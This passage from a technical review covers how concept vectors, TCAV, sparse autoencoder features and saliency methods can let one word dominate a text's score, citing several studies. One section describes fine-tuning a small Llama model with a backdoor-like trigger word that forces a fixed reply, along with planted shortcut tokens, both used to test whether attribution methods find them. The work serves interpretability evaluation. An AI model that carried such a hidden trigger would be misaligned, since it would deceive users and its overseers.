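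In *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026) tried the recipe on 19,257 sentences from three collections: Facebook posts, a mixture of genres from letters to travel guides, and literary texts that include Danish hymns and Hemingway's prose. Human readers had rated every sentence for sentiment. The rank correlation between scores and ratings was 0.66 to 0.70 when the vector came from the same collection as the scored sentences, and 0.64 to 0.67 when it came from a different one. A vector that depended on a word especially common in one collection would probably have transferred less well, but a word that all three collections use in the same way could still strongly affect the scores.

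The same study found that neutral sentences sit off to one side of the line between the positive and negative ones, which gives the cloud of sentences the curved shape mentioned in the paper's title. A single direction therefore only approximates how this model represents sentiment.

### One large projection in an average

Language models produce a vector for each token, so scoring a whole text requires a way to combine them. Many researchers take the average. Projection is a linear operation, which means that projecting the average vector gives the same result as averaging the tokens' own projections:

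((1/n) Σ hᵢ) · u = (1/n) Σ (hᵢ · u), where u = v / ‖v‖

Suppose a text has ten tokens, one with a projection of 8 and nine with projections of 0.1. The average is (8 + 0.9)/10 = 0.89, and without the largest projection it is 0.1. One token supplies 90% of the score. Other ways of combining the tokens give very different results:

| Text score | All ten tokens | Without the largest |
|---|---|---|
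| Mean | 0.89 | 0.1 |
| Median | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Maximum | 8 | 0.1 |

The maximum depends on one token by design. A single extreme token has little effect on the median, but that isn't always an improvement, since a short review may have only one word that expresses the verdict.

With the mean, the same word counts for less in a longer text. If the token scoring 8 is surrounded by 99 tokens scoring 0.1, the text's score falls to 0.179, and the top token contributes 45% of it. The share also depends on where zero is set. Lyngbaek and colleagues standardise their scores, which includes subtracting the average score of all the texts. If that average were 0.1, the ten-token text would score 0.79 before any rescaling, and the top token would contribute all of it.

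### Words in the examples that define the concept

One word can also dominate a concept score because of the examples used to define the concept. Suppose activations have just two coordinates. The first is 1 if the text contains "superb" and 0 if it doesn't. The second runs from −1 for a damning text to 1 for a glowing one. If the favourable examples all contain "superb" but are otherwise lukewarm, they might average 0.1 on the second coordinate, while the unfavourable ones never contain the word and average −0.1. Subtracting the unfavourable average from the favourable one gives the concept vector (1, 0.2), which mostly detects "superb".

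A glowing review without the word "superb" has activations of (0, 1) and scores about 0.2. "A superb trailer for a dreadful film" has activations of (1, −1) and scores about 0.8. Anyone who knew only that the vector came from favourable and unfavourable reviews would call both results sentiment scores.

Some methods define a concept with a list of anchor words instead of example texts. *Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text* (Deng and Li, 2026) does this for posts on a Chinese fitness app. Its positive anchors for goal commitment include words for "determination" and "persistence", and its negative anchors include words for "delay" and "hesitation". The concept vector is the average of the positive anchors' word vectors minus the average of the negative anchors' word vectors, scaled to a length of 1. A post's score is the projection of its average word vector onto the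 concept vector.

They began with 260 candidate words for seven concepts. After a vocabulary check and a review by three experts, they kept 232, or about 17 for each end of each scale. They compared the scores with human annotations for two of the concepts. The rank correlation was 0.895 for how specific a stated goal was and 0.850 for physical and emotional state.

To check whether such a scale depends on one anchor word, a researcher can drop each anchor in turn, rebuild the vector, rescore the same texts and compare the new scores with the old ones. How far the vector can move depends on how many anchors there are and how similar they are. If n anchor vectors have equal length and every pair has cosine c, the average without one anchor has a cosine of √(qₙ/qₙ₋₁) with the full average, where qₙ = (1 + (n − 1)c)/n.

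Deng and Li report an average cosine of 0.41 among the positive anchors for past success and only 0.07 among the negative anchors for learning from others. Putting those values into the formula gives the following cosines between the old and new averages. These cosines are theoretical and do not come from rescoring the fitness posts.

| Anchors at one end of the scale | Similar anchors (c = 0.41) | Dissimilar anchors (c = 0.07) |
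|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.998 | 0.987 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

A single word hardly changes the average of 17 anchors, but it makes a substantial difference when there are only three dissimilar ones. Real word vectors also differ in length, and Deng and Li average them without rescaling, so an anchor with an unusually long vector has more influence than the table shows.

Stable scores would show that no single anchor is responsible for the result, but not that the anchors together measure commitment. If all the positive anchors tend to appear in posts about training plans, the vector may measure talk about training plans, no matter which anchor is removed. A few texts' scores can also change a lot even when the old and new scores are highly correlated across a large collection.

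The check also leaves the word in the scored texts. If a researcher drops "persistence" from the anchors, the word will probably still score highly wherever it appears in a post, because its vector resembles those of the remaining anchors. To test whether a score depends on a word in the texts, the researcher has to remove the word from them.

A single word's influence matters most in short posts. Deng and Li give each unknown word a vector of zeros but still count it in the average. In a post with one known word and nine unknown ones, the known word supplies the entire score. They cite as an advantage that their method scores every annotated post about physical and emotional state, while exact matching of the anchors scores only 9.7% of them. Some of those extra scores may depend on very few words.

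### Whether the prediction depends on the concept

A high projection means the model's activations contain information about a concept, but the model may not use that information in its prediction. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026) examined both points in two small Qwen2.5 models. They derived vectors for eight emotions, including joy, gratitude, anger and disgust, from texts that people had labelled by emotion. They then projected the average activations of tweets onto these vectors. Using only the eight projections, a simple classifier told positive tweets from negative ones with accuracies of 88.66% and 90.70%.

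Next they removed the emotion directions from the activations and had the models classify the texts themselves. Any large change to the activations can reduce accuracy, so they compared this with removing random directions, which changed the activations by the same amount. On tweets, removing the emotion directions lowered accuracy by 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than removing random ones. On film-review sentences from SST-2, the extra loss was 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The models may well have had the same information along other directions, which would make the emotion directions redundant.

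TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, measures a concept's effect on a prediction without removing anything. It began in 2018 as a method for image classifiers, where the standard example tests whether stripes matter for the class "zebra". The version for text works as follows:

1. Run the concept examples through the classifier and average their activations at one layer to get a concept vector v.
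2. For each of many other texts, compute how fast the logit of the chosen class rises as the text's activations move slightly in the direction of v.
3. Report the fraction of texts for which the logit rises.
4. Repeat this with vectors from different samples of the examples, and compare the results with those for vectors from random texts.

The rate in the second step is a directional derivative. If r is the activation vector of text x, and h(r) is the logit that the rest of the network computes from it, then

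S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(r + εv) − h(r)] / ε = ∇h(r) · v

and, for a set X of texts,

TCAV = |{x in X : S(x) > 0}| / |X|

The original image version trains a linear classifier to separate concept examples from random ones, and uses the direction perpendicular to the classifier's decision boundary instead of an average.

One extreme text cannot dominate the TCAV score, because TCAV counts only the sign of each text's derivative, not its size. If one text has a derivative of 8 and nine have −0.1, the mean is 0.71, which suggests that the concept raises the logit. The TCAV score is 10%, because the logit rises for only one text in ten. If the other nine have 0.1 instead, the score is 100% with or without the extreme text.

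This protects against an unusual text among those tested, but not against a vector that detects a single word. Suppose a classifier's logit in the two-coordinate example is 3 times the "superb" coordinate. Its gradient is then (3, 0) for every text. With the flawed vector (1, 0.2), the derivative is always 3, so TCAV gives 100%. With a vector of (0, 1), from examples that differ in overall sentiment but not in their use of "superb", the derivative is always 0, so TCAV gives 0%. The 100% score would look like strong evidence that the classifier uses positive sentiment, although it uses only the word "superb".

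### Sentiment and swear words in toxicity classifiers

Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) limited this problem in *Towards Procedural Fairness* by using very short examples. They tested a RoBERTa classifier trained on over 1.8 million online comments, which gives separate scores for toxicity, insults, obscenity and other categories. Every concept example had the form "They are terrible", with a different adjective each time. The researchers took 100 adjectives for each of five levels of sentiment from a lexicon of human ratings. For each level, they built 100 vectors, each from 50 randomly chosen examples, and tested them on 1,000 random tweets.

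All the levels share the words "They are", so those words cannot explain a difference between levels. No adjective appears in all the examples. The table shows average TCAV scores for three of the classifier's categories, along with two controls.

| Concept | Toxicity | Insult | Obscene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Negative | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0 |
| Neutral, positive or very positive | 0 | 0 | 0 |
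| Control: "They are" plus a swear word | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Control: random tweets | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores for toxicity and insults rise as the adjectives become more negative, while the score for obscenity responds only to swear words. Individual sentences fit the same pattern. The classifier gave "I saw these people" a toxicity probability of 0.01. Adding "They are terrible" raised it to 0.56, but adding "They are wonderful" left it at 0.01.

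The zeros are harder to interpret. Nejadgholi and colleagues take them to mean that the classifier is not sensitive to the concept, but TCAV also gives 0 if moving towards the concept lowers the logit for every text. The zeros for positive adjectives could therefore mean that praise lowers the classifier's estimate of a comment's toxicity. Even random tweets score 0, possibly because their average vector points towards ordinary, harmless text.

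The researchers then replaced "They" with the name of an identity group. For some categories, the classifier became sensitive to neutral adjectives, and in some cases even to positive ones. Because every example for a given group now shared the group's name, the name became part of the concept vector. This was the point of the experiment, since only the name changed. In a collection of real comments about one group, the group's name could enter the vector unnoticed, and the score would still be labeled "negative sentiment".

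The concept of abuse is harder to separate from its vocabulary. Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022), in *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, compared explicit abuse, which contains insults or open rudeness and often swear words, with implicit abuse, which conveys hostility indirectly. They trained classifiers on general abuse from before the Covid-19 pandemic and tested them on two sets of tweets about the pandemic. In one set, 85% of the anti-Asian tweets were explicit, compared with 8% of those in a sample they annotated from the other.

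A classifier trained on Wikipedia comments had an F1 score of 0.69 on the mostly explicit set but 0.27 on the mostly implicit one, and a classifier trained on general tweets scored 0.65 and 0.29. When the researchers trained a classifier on mostly implicit anti-Asian tweets, it scored 0.74 on new tweets of that kind, so classifiers can learn to detect implicit abuse.

Vocabulary explains part of the gap. Of the 100 most frequent words in the abusive Wikipedia comments, 33 were also among the top 100 in the explicit set, and about a quarter of those were hateful or profane. The implicit set shared only 15, none hateful. Nejadgholi and colleagues also used TCAV to measure the classifiers' sensitivity to explicit and implicit abuse as two separate concepts, and concluded that the difference in sensitivity explains the difference in performance. That seems plausible, but the explicit examples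 have swear words in common and the implicit ones have no similar marker, so high sensitivity to the explicit concept may be sensitivity to a few swear words.

### Why more examples may not stabilise TCAV

Counting signs has another drawback. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) show in *α-TCAV* that using more concept examples makes the vector more reliable but doesn't always make the score more reliable. The vector's variance falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of examples. But if the concept has almost no effect on the prediction, the derivative is close to zero, and a tiny error in the vector determines whether the derivative is counted as positive or negative.

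If the true derivative of a linear classifier is exactly 0, the estimated derivative might typically be off by 0.1 with 100 examples and by 0.01 with 10,000. In both cases it comes out positive about half the time. The gradient of a linear classifier is the same for every text, so the estimated derivative has the same sign for every text, and TCAV gives either 0% or 100% depending on which examples were sampled.

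The usual remedy is to divide the examples into several groups, compute a vector and a TCAV score for each, and average the scores. But each vector is then noisier because it comes from fewer examples. Schnoor and colleagues instead use all the examples to compute one vector and replace each yes-or-no vote with Φ(αS), where S is the derivative and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With α = 1, a derivative of 0.1 counts as 0.54, one of −0.1 as 0.46, and one of 8 as almost exactly 1. An error that changes a derivative from 0.1 to −0.1 therefore changes the vote by 0.08 instead of 1, and no text can contribute more than one vote. A larger α makes the result more like ordinary TCAV.

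The toxicity results may show this instability. For very negative adjectives, the 100 TCAV scores for toxicity had a standard deviation of 0.04. For merely negative adjectives, it was 0.26, around an average of 0.47. The smaller effect of those adjectives could explain the wider spread, but so could greater differences in how the classifier treats them. The average alone would not show that another sample of the same adjectives could have given a much higher or lower score.

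### Sentiment stored at commas

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* that the words with the highest projections on a map of token projections can be a misleading guide to where a concept is located. They studied GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small language models, and used five methods to derive sentiment directions from template sentences such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it". In GPT-2's first layer, the directions had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 with one another.

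A word's projection depends on the layer. In "You never fail", the word "fail" projects towards negative sentiment in the early layers of GPT-2 but towards positive sentiment later, once the model has combined it with "never". Across 27 examples of negation, the negated word's projection changed sign between the first and tenth layers in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the method. A sentiment map from an early layer mostly shows what words mean on their own, and it can contradict a map from a later layer.

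Sentiment also spreads to tokens that express none, such as commas. Tigges and colleagues gave Pythia-2.8b short stories in which, for example, John hates parties and Mark loves them, and had the model predict how one of them would feel about an invitation. They then replaced some of the model's activations with those from a version of the story with the preferences reversed, while keeping its attention patterns fixed. Replacing the activations for the full phrases that state the preferences, including their commas, reduced the logit difference between the two possible answers by 75%. Replacing only the words before the commas reduced it by 38%, and replacing only the commas by 37%.

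Punctuation mattered more when the question was farther from the phrases. When the question came soon after phrases ending in full stops, the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of the phrases before them. When 22 irrelevant tokens followed each phrase, the full stops had 1.15 times the effect of the phrases.

The researchers also tested film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the collection from which SST-2 comes. They chose sentences that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. They then removed (ablated) the sentiment direction in different places:

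| Ablation | Fall in logit difference | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction, every token | 71% | 38 points |
| Sentiment direction, commas only | 18% | 18 points |
| Random directions, every token | under 1% | under 1 point |
| Whole comma vector, replaced by the average comma vector | 17% | 19 points |

With chance at 50%, removing the direction everywhere eliminates 76% of the accuracy above chance, and removing it only at the commas eliminates 36%. Tigges and colleagues therefore attribute nearly half of the direction's effect to commas. Measured by logit difference, the commas' share is only about a quarter (18 out of 71).

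The direction came from a procedure that searches for the largest effect on the output. In a related test on Pythia-1.4b, swapping the projections of positive and negative phrases at one layer flipped 53.5% of predictions with that direction, but only 17.4% with the simple difference of averages. A less carefully fitted direction might have given smaller ablation effects. But the result for the whole comma vector doesn't depend on the choice of direction, and it confirms that the commas mattered.

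In a text with one strong word, the word that introduces the sentiment and the token whose activations hold it may be different. Suppose "superb" has a projection of 5, a later comma has 3 and eight other tokens have 0.1 each, for an average of 0.88. Leaving "superb" out of the average gives 0.42. But if the comma's projection comes from "superb", deleting the word and running the model again might lower the score to about 0.1. In that case, omitting the token from the average understates how much the score depends on the word. A map of the same projections would also give the comma 34% of the total, even though the comma itself doesn't express approval.

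### Features that respond to one token

Researchers can also find candidate concepts without choosing examples first, by training a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Each direction is a feature, and the autoencoder gives it an activation for every token, usually zero. A feature that is active mainly in favourable reviews may respond only to the word "superb", even though its activation looks like a score for positive sentiment.

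Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, give a mathematical reason why one word might drive a concept score. They suppose that a concept always comes with the same cue word, which adds a component of size a along one direction. The rest of the concept varies from text to text and has a total strength of b, spread over m other directions. Autoencoders are often trained with a penalty of λ times the sum of the activations' absolute values. If the directions are at right angles, this penalty shrinks each component by λ/2 and sets any component smaller than λ/2 to zero.

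When a = b = 1, m = 100 and λ = 0.4, the cue keeps 0.8 of its size and 64% of its energy (the square of its size). The other components have a typical size of only 0.1, so the threshold of 0.2 eliminates most of them. Under the formula that Ma and colleagues derive, at most 5.4% of these components' energy is expected to remain. The autoencoder therefore keeps the word but loses most of the concept. This simplified model takes the directions as given, and the researchers use it only to motivate their experiments.

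Two measures help to identify features that respond to a single token. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, compute them from the 20 tokens that activate a feature most strongly:

gap ratio = (v₁ − v₂) / v₁

lexical purity = (number of the 20 places held by the most common word) / 20

Here v₁ and v₂ are the two highest activations, and purity treats variants such as "superb" and "Superb" as the same word. If the highest activations are 10 and 6 and "superb" holds 14 places, the gap ratio is 0.4 and the purity is 0.7. Cho and colleagues require a gap ratio of at least 0.3, a purity of at least 0.6 and a complete word rather than a fragment. In GPT-2 Small, 364 features across twelve layers (about 0.12% of those examined) meet all three conditions, and 91% of the 364 are in the first layer.

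The gap ratio is weak evidence by itself. The researchers calculated that random activations can produce values as high as 0.77 (the 99th percentile). The ratio can also fail to show that "superb" dominates when the word holds both of the top places, because it then compares the word with itself.

Many other features respond to a family of words. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* lists a feature, from one layer of Gemma-2-9B, whose associated tokens include "positive", "favorable", "triumphant" and "prosperous". This feature would have low lexical purity, but it might still represent only those words.

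### Inserting the token into other texts

Ma and colleagues tested whether a few words are enough to activate features that seem to represent something more abstract. They looked for features of reasoning in models from the Gemma and Llama families. They compared each feature's activations on texts with step-by-step reasoning and on ordinary web text, and kept the 100 features with the largest standardised differences. A text's score was the feature's highest activation at any token, so one word could determine the score.

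They then found the tokens that activated each feature most strongly in the reasoning texts and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. They tried several methods, including placing three tokens at the start, scattering them, and adding short phrases or the words that usually come before the token. They classified each feature by the largest effect that any of these methods produced, measured in standard deviations (Cohen's d). These are the two extremes among their main results, for 100 features each:

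| Model and layer | Large effect (0.8 or more) | Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | Small (0.2 to 0.5) | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 17 | 58 | 13 | 19 | 10 |

Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, inserted tokens activated 45% to 90% of the features, including those with small effects. Counting only large effects, the range was 23% to 66% in the 14 main combinations. Choosing the largest effect from several methods also raises the figures.

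Ma and colleagues used a language model to write counterexamples for 248 of the features that inserted tokens did not activate. The model wrote texts without reasoning that still activated each feature, and paraphrased reasoning texts so that the feature stayed almost inactive. None of the 248 passed as a genuine reasoning feature, and many responded to stock openings such as "Let's break down". However, the standard was so strict that a feature that tracked reasoning imperfectly would also have failed.

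The same test would need changes for sentiment. Inserting "superb" into a neutral review may make the review more favourable, so a positive-sentiment feature should respond, whereas inserting "Wait" into a news report doesn't turn the report into reasoning. Better test texts would contain the word without the sentiment, as in "A superb trailer for a dreadful film", or praise a film without using any of the words that most strongly activate the feature.

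### Removing single-token features

Token insertion shows what activates a feature, but not whether the model uses it. Cho and colleagues tested this by removing features from the activations of Gemma, Llama and DeepSeek models. They selected features differently from the method above. They compared each feature's direction with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, and chose features that matched one token much better than any other. The results therefore apply to features that resemble a token's embedding, and not directly to those that pass the gap-ratio and purity thresholds.

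For each feature, they ran the model on text from the web, subtracted the feature's contribution wherever it was active, and recorded how much the logit of the feature's own token changed. As controls, they removed other features of similar strength. In 178 of the 208 layers they tested, removing single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than removing the controls, after correction for multiple comparisons. The exceptions were mostly in Gemma-3-1B, where 27 of 51 tests were significant.

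Removing a feature lowered its token's logit by an average of 0.522 for numbers and 0.220 for function words such as "the", but only 0.063 for common nouns. The change exceeded 0.1 for 58% of the number features and 13% of the noun features. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-1B, removing features in later layers had a larger effect on the token's logit, while removing them in early layers disrupted the following layers more.

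When a feature was removed, other features often compensated. After each removal, Cho and colleagues ranked all the tokens by how strongly the activations at that layer pointed to them. With LlamaScope, one family of autoencoders, the feature's own token stayed within twice its original rank for 96% to 98% of features. With GemmaScope, another family, the figure was 62% to 71% in two Gemma-2 models and 91% in Gemma-3-1B. The researchers attributed the difference to how each family was trained. But their main tests used LlamaScope only on Llama-based models and GemmaScope only on Gemma models, so differences between the models could also explain it.

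*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* reports much larger effects for features tied to a coherent group of tokens. Removing one changed the logit of its main token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for matched features without such a group. The paper measured each effect on the text that activated the feature most strongly, while Cho and colleagues averaged over ordinary text. This difference in method probably explains much of the gap in results.

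Both experiments measure how a feature affects the logit of its own token. This effect matters when a model is predicting the next word, but a sentiment classifier processing a review that contains "superb" has to output "positive" or "negative". Removing the feature for "superb" could make the model less likely to output that word without changing how it classifies the review.

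## Tests in which the important word is known in advance

Nobody knows the correct attributions for an ordinary trained classifier, so it is hard to tell whether a saliency map is right. Researchers therefore build cases in which they know the answer. They can plant an artificial token that decides the label and check whether a scoring method ranks it first, which exposes methods that miss an important word. They can also train a classifier on random labels, so that no token should stand out, and check whether the method still scores some tokens above others. This can expose methods that pick out words for no good reason.

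### Planting a token that decides the label

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* gives a detailed protocol for planting tokens. The researchers sampled texts from a real dataset such as SST-2, inserted special tokens at random positions, and set the label by those tokens alone, whatever the text said. They then added these texts to the original data, which made the dataset 20% larger. They tried three rules:

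- **Single token:** "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
- **Token in context:** "#0" and "#1" decide the label only if another special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both "#0" and "#1" are present, and whichever comes first decides the label.

The researchers modelled the two-token rules on film ratings such as "3 out of 10", in which "3" means little by itself. For these rules, they also inserted single special tokens into some of the original texts without changing the labels.

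Two checks confirmed that a model had learned the rule. On a test set in which every text contains the planted tokens, the model should be almost 100% accurate. A model trained on the unmodified data should do no better than chance on the same texts, because otherwise the ordinary words would also predict the label. Across three datasets and three rules, the lowest accuracy was 99.7% for BERT and 99.8% for an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text one token at a time. The models trained on unmodified data all scored 50%.

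These checks are convincing for the single token but weaker for the token in context, because every text in the synthetic test set contains both tokens. A model that ignored the context token and looked only at "#0" or "#1" would also score 100%. The lone tokens in the training data discourage this, but the accuracy figures don't prove that both tokens matter equally. Brom's invented tokens showed a similar gap between following a rule and producing the expected pattern of outputs.

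### Precision at k and mean rank

Let T(x) be the set of k planted tokens that decide the label of text x, and let topₖ(x) be the k tokens with the highest scores. Precision at k is the average share of the planted tokens among those top k, over a test set D:

precision at k = (1/|D|) Σ |topₖ(x) ∩ T(x)| / k

Here k is 1 for the single token and 2 for the other rules. Mean rank measures how far down the ranking one has to go, on average, to find all the planted tokens:

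mean rank = (1/|D|) Σ min{r : T(x) ⊆ topᵣ(x)}

If a method puts one token of a planted pair first and the other ninth, precision at 2 is 0.5 and the rank is 9. The best possible mean rank is 1 for a single token and 2 for a pair.

Both measures depend only on the order of the scores. A method that gives the planted token 6% of the total and every other token slightly less gets the same result as one that gives it 99%. The measures can therefore show that a method misses an important word, but not that it exaggerates a word's importance.

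### Different winners on BERT and on LSTMs

The table gives precision on SST-2, with logits as the output for the gradient-based methods.

| Method | BERT, single | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mean of the slopes | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
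| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients, mask token (BERT) or unknown-word token (LSTM) | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

On BERT, the gradient norm finds the planted token almost every time, while gradient times input usually misses it. On the LSTM, gradient times input always finds a single planted token and does clearly better than the norm on pairs. The reversal is even larger for single tokens in a dataset of toxic comments, where gradient times input scores 1.00 on the LSTM and the norm scores 0.37. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that BERT's residual connections, which carry information past each layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy.

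A method that reliably finds a single important token can do worse when two tokens matter together. On the LSTM trained on IMDB reviews, which are about ten times as long as SST-2 sentences, the precision of gradient times input falls from 1.00 for the single token to 0.35 for the token in context. LIME also does worse on pairs, and its results depend on what replaces the words it removes. On BERT, its precision for the token in context is 0.88 with the unknown-word token but 0.62 with the mask token. The researchers suggest that this is because their fine-tuning on the classification task included unknown-word tokens but no masks.

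On BERT, integrated gradients from a zero baseline does exactly as well as gradient times input, whether it uses 100 steps or 1,000. This is possibly because a straight path from zero only makes the embeddings longer, and BERT normalises them before the first attention layer, which would largely cancel the change.

All these figures come from a single run, with one trained model per setting. Testing on many texts doesn't make up for having only one model, because every text contains the same few planted tokens and the model learned each token's embedding only once. The difference between 0.98 and 0.99 is meaningless, and another training run might change even the 0.29 considerably.

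### Planted tokens at the bottom of the ranking

The mean ranks suggest that gradient times input has low precision on BERT because it often gives the planted token a large negative score when the score should be positive. Tokens are ranked from the most positive score to the most negative, so such a token comes last.

A random ranking of n tokens puts the planted one at position (n + 1)/2 on average, so the mean ranks reported for random scores reveal roughly how long the texts are. Combining precision with mean rank also gives the planted token's average position in the texts where it did not come first:

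| Dataset, single token | Precision | Mean rank | Average position when not first | Approximate tokens per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.29 | 17 | 24 | 21 |
| Toxic comments | 0.41 | 33 | 55 | 53 |
| IMDB | 0.59 | 106 | 257 | 239 |

(The lengths are slightly low because they come from the LSTM results, and BERT splits words into more pieces.) When gradient times input does not rank the planted token first, it apparently ranks it last or nearly last. The token might still be the dominant word in a saliency map that shades words by absolute score, but in a map with separate colours for positive and negative scores, it would seem to count against the prediction it caused.

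The mean of the slopes shows a similar pattern. The norm of the same slopes is never negative, so it can't produce this error, which may explain much of its advantage on BERT. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* does not report how well gradient times input performs when the ranking ignores signs.

### A trigger word in a newer language model

Few replications use newer models. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) come closest in *XAI-Units*, where they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small LLM, to answer any prompt containing the word "Bumfuzzle" with one particular Chinese character and to answer other prompts as usual. This is text generation, but the choice between the fixed reply and a normal one resembles a two-class decision.

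They trained two versions. One kept its general abilities and solved about half of a set of school maths problems, like the original model. They trained the other harder on the trigger, and it solved only 8%. Both gave the fixed reply to every trigger prompt in the test. The table shows roughly what share of the total positive attribution went to the trigger:

| Method | Version with normal abilities | Version trained harder |
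|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

The methods rank in the same order in both columns, but the shares are very different. Leave-one-out gives the trigger all the credit in one model and less than a tenth in the other, although the trigger controls the reply in both. Lee and colleagues do not explain the drop. If removing any other word slightly changes the probability of the reply, those small effects could add up over a long prompt. The top word could then have a low share even if it completely controls the reply.

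Integrated gradients does worst in both versions. Lee and colleagues suspect that this is because the path between two tokens passes through inputs that correspond to no text. They also used an empty or white-space token as the baseline. They did not test the gradient norm, the most successful method on BERT, so their results don't show whether its success carries over to LLMs.

The same benchmark also exposed a software error. Lee and colleagues built a small network by hand in which some inputs add the same amount to every class's logit and so cannot affect the probabilities. DeepLIFT, another attribution method, should give these inputs a score of zero, but the version in the widely used Captum library gave them an average squared score of 62.9. When Lee and colleagues explained the logits and applied the normalisation step recommended by DeepLIFT's inventors, the error fell to zero. A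 bug can therefore make a feature look dominant even when the method is sound.

### Training on random labels

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) generated sequences of 20 tokens and gave each one of two labels at random, so the tokens carried no information about the label. One dataset mixed "table", "the" and full stops. Another contained only full stops and commas, and a third contained different punctuation marks in random order, with no mark used twice. Each dataset had 8,000 sequences for training and 1,000 for testing.

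The researchers fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT, a redesigned version from 2024, with ten random seeds each. As expected, the classifiers did no better than chance. They then applied six methods to the classifiers: LIME, a version of SHAP that groups neighbouring tokens, the plain gradient, integrated gradients, and the two gradient methods multiplied by the input. For each test sequence, they recorded the top-ranked token and its position. An unbiased method's top tokens should be spread evenly over the 20 positions and over the kinds of token.

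To compare two such distributions, P and Q, they used the Jensen–Shannon distance:

JS(P, Q) = √(½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)), where mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The study has three measures based on it:

- **Bias-cons** is the average distance between the distributions from each pair of seeds. A low value means that the preferences are similar from one training run to another.
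- **Bias-agg** is the distance between a method's pooled distribution over all ten seeds and an even distribution.
- **Bias-attr** is the average distance between a method's pooled distribution and those of the other five methods.

Averaged over the six methods, Bias-agg was as follows:

| Tokens in the dataset | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Kind of token, BERT | Kind of token, ModernBERT |
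|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the", full stops | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Full stops and commas | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Different punctuation marks | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

The plain gradient had the strongest position bias in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. For ModernBERT on full stops and commas, it strongly favoured the start of the sequence. Its position bias there was 0.66, about what it would be if the top tokens were spread evenly over only 7 of the 20 positions. Integrated gradients had a much weaker position bias in this case (0.16), but it favoured full stops over commas. Its lexical bias of 0.10 corresponds to a split of about 62 to 38.

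The plain gradient with ModernBERT had the strongest lexical bias, 0.56, on the different punctuation marks. A method that spread its choices evenly over half of the marks and never chose the others would score the same. Kamp and colleagues do not say whether their plain gradient is the norm, the mean or some other summary of the slopes. In the planted-token tests, that choice changed precision on BERT from 0.99 to 0.41.

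ModernBERT had less position bias than BERT in 13 of 18 comparisons, and BERT had less lexical bias in 15 of 18. Kamp and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, but with only two models it could as easily be a coincidence.

### Whose bias it is

The random labels ensure that no token helps to predict the label of a new sequence, but the classifier can still rely on one. For example, it may have learned by accident to favour one class when a sequence starts with a comma. An attribution that highlights the first token would then be faithful.

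Kamp and colleagues introduced Bias-attr because Bias-agg mixes the model's preferences with the method's. In all six combinations, the method whose choice of positions differed most from the others' was also the furthest from an even distribution. They cautiously conclude that an outlying method is more likely to be wrong. But the plain gradient measures sensitivity, while several of the other methods estimate contributions, so it could differ from them and still measure sensitivity correctly. Five methods that share an assumption can also all give the same wrong answer.

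The most direct test of the top token's influence is to remove it and measure the effect. Kamp and colleagues did this for the dataset of different punctuation marks and found an average change of at most 0.01 in what they describe as the probability of the correct label. A token with almost no influence could produce this result, and a map scaled to the highest score would still show that token in full colour. But a token that strongly favours one class could also produce it. When labels are random, such a token raises the probability of the correct label for some sequences and lowers it for others, so large effects can average out to nearly zero. The average size of the change, ignoring its direction, would have been more informative.

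The experiment also records only which token scores highest, without its margin over the others. It can therefore show that a method favours a certain position, but not that the method makes the token there dominate the explanation.

### The same methods on sentences about causes

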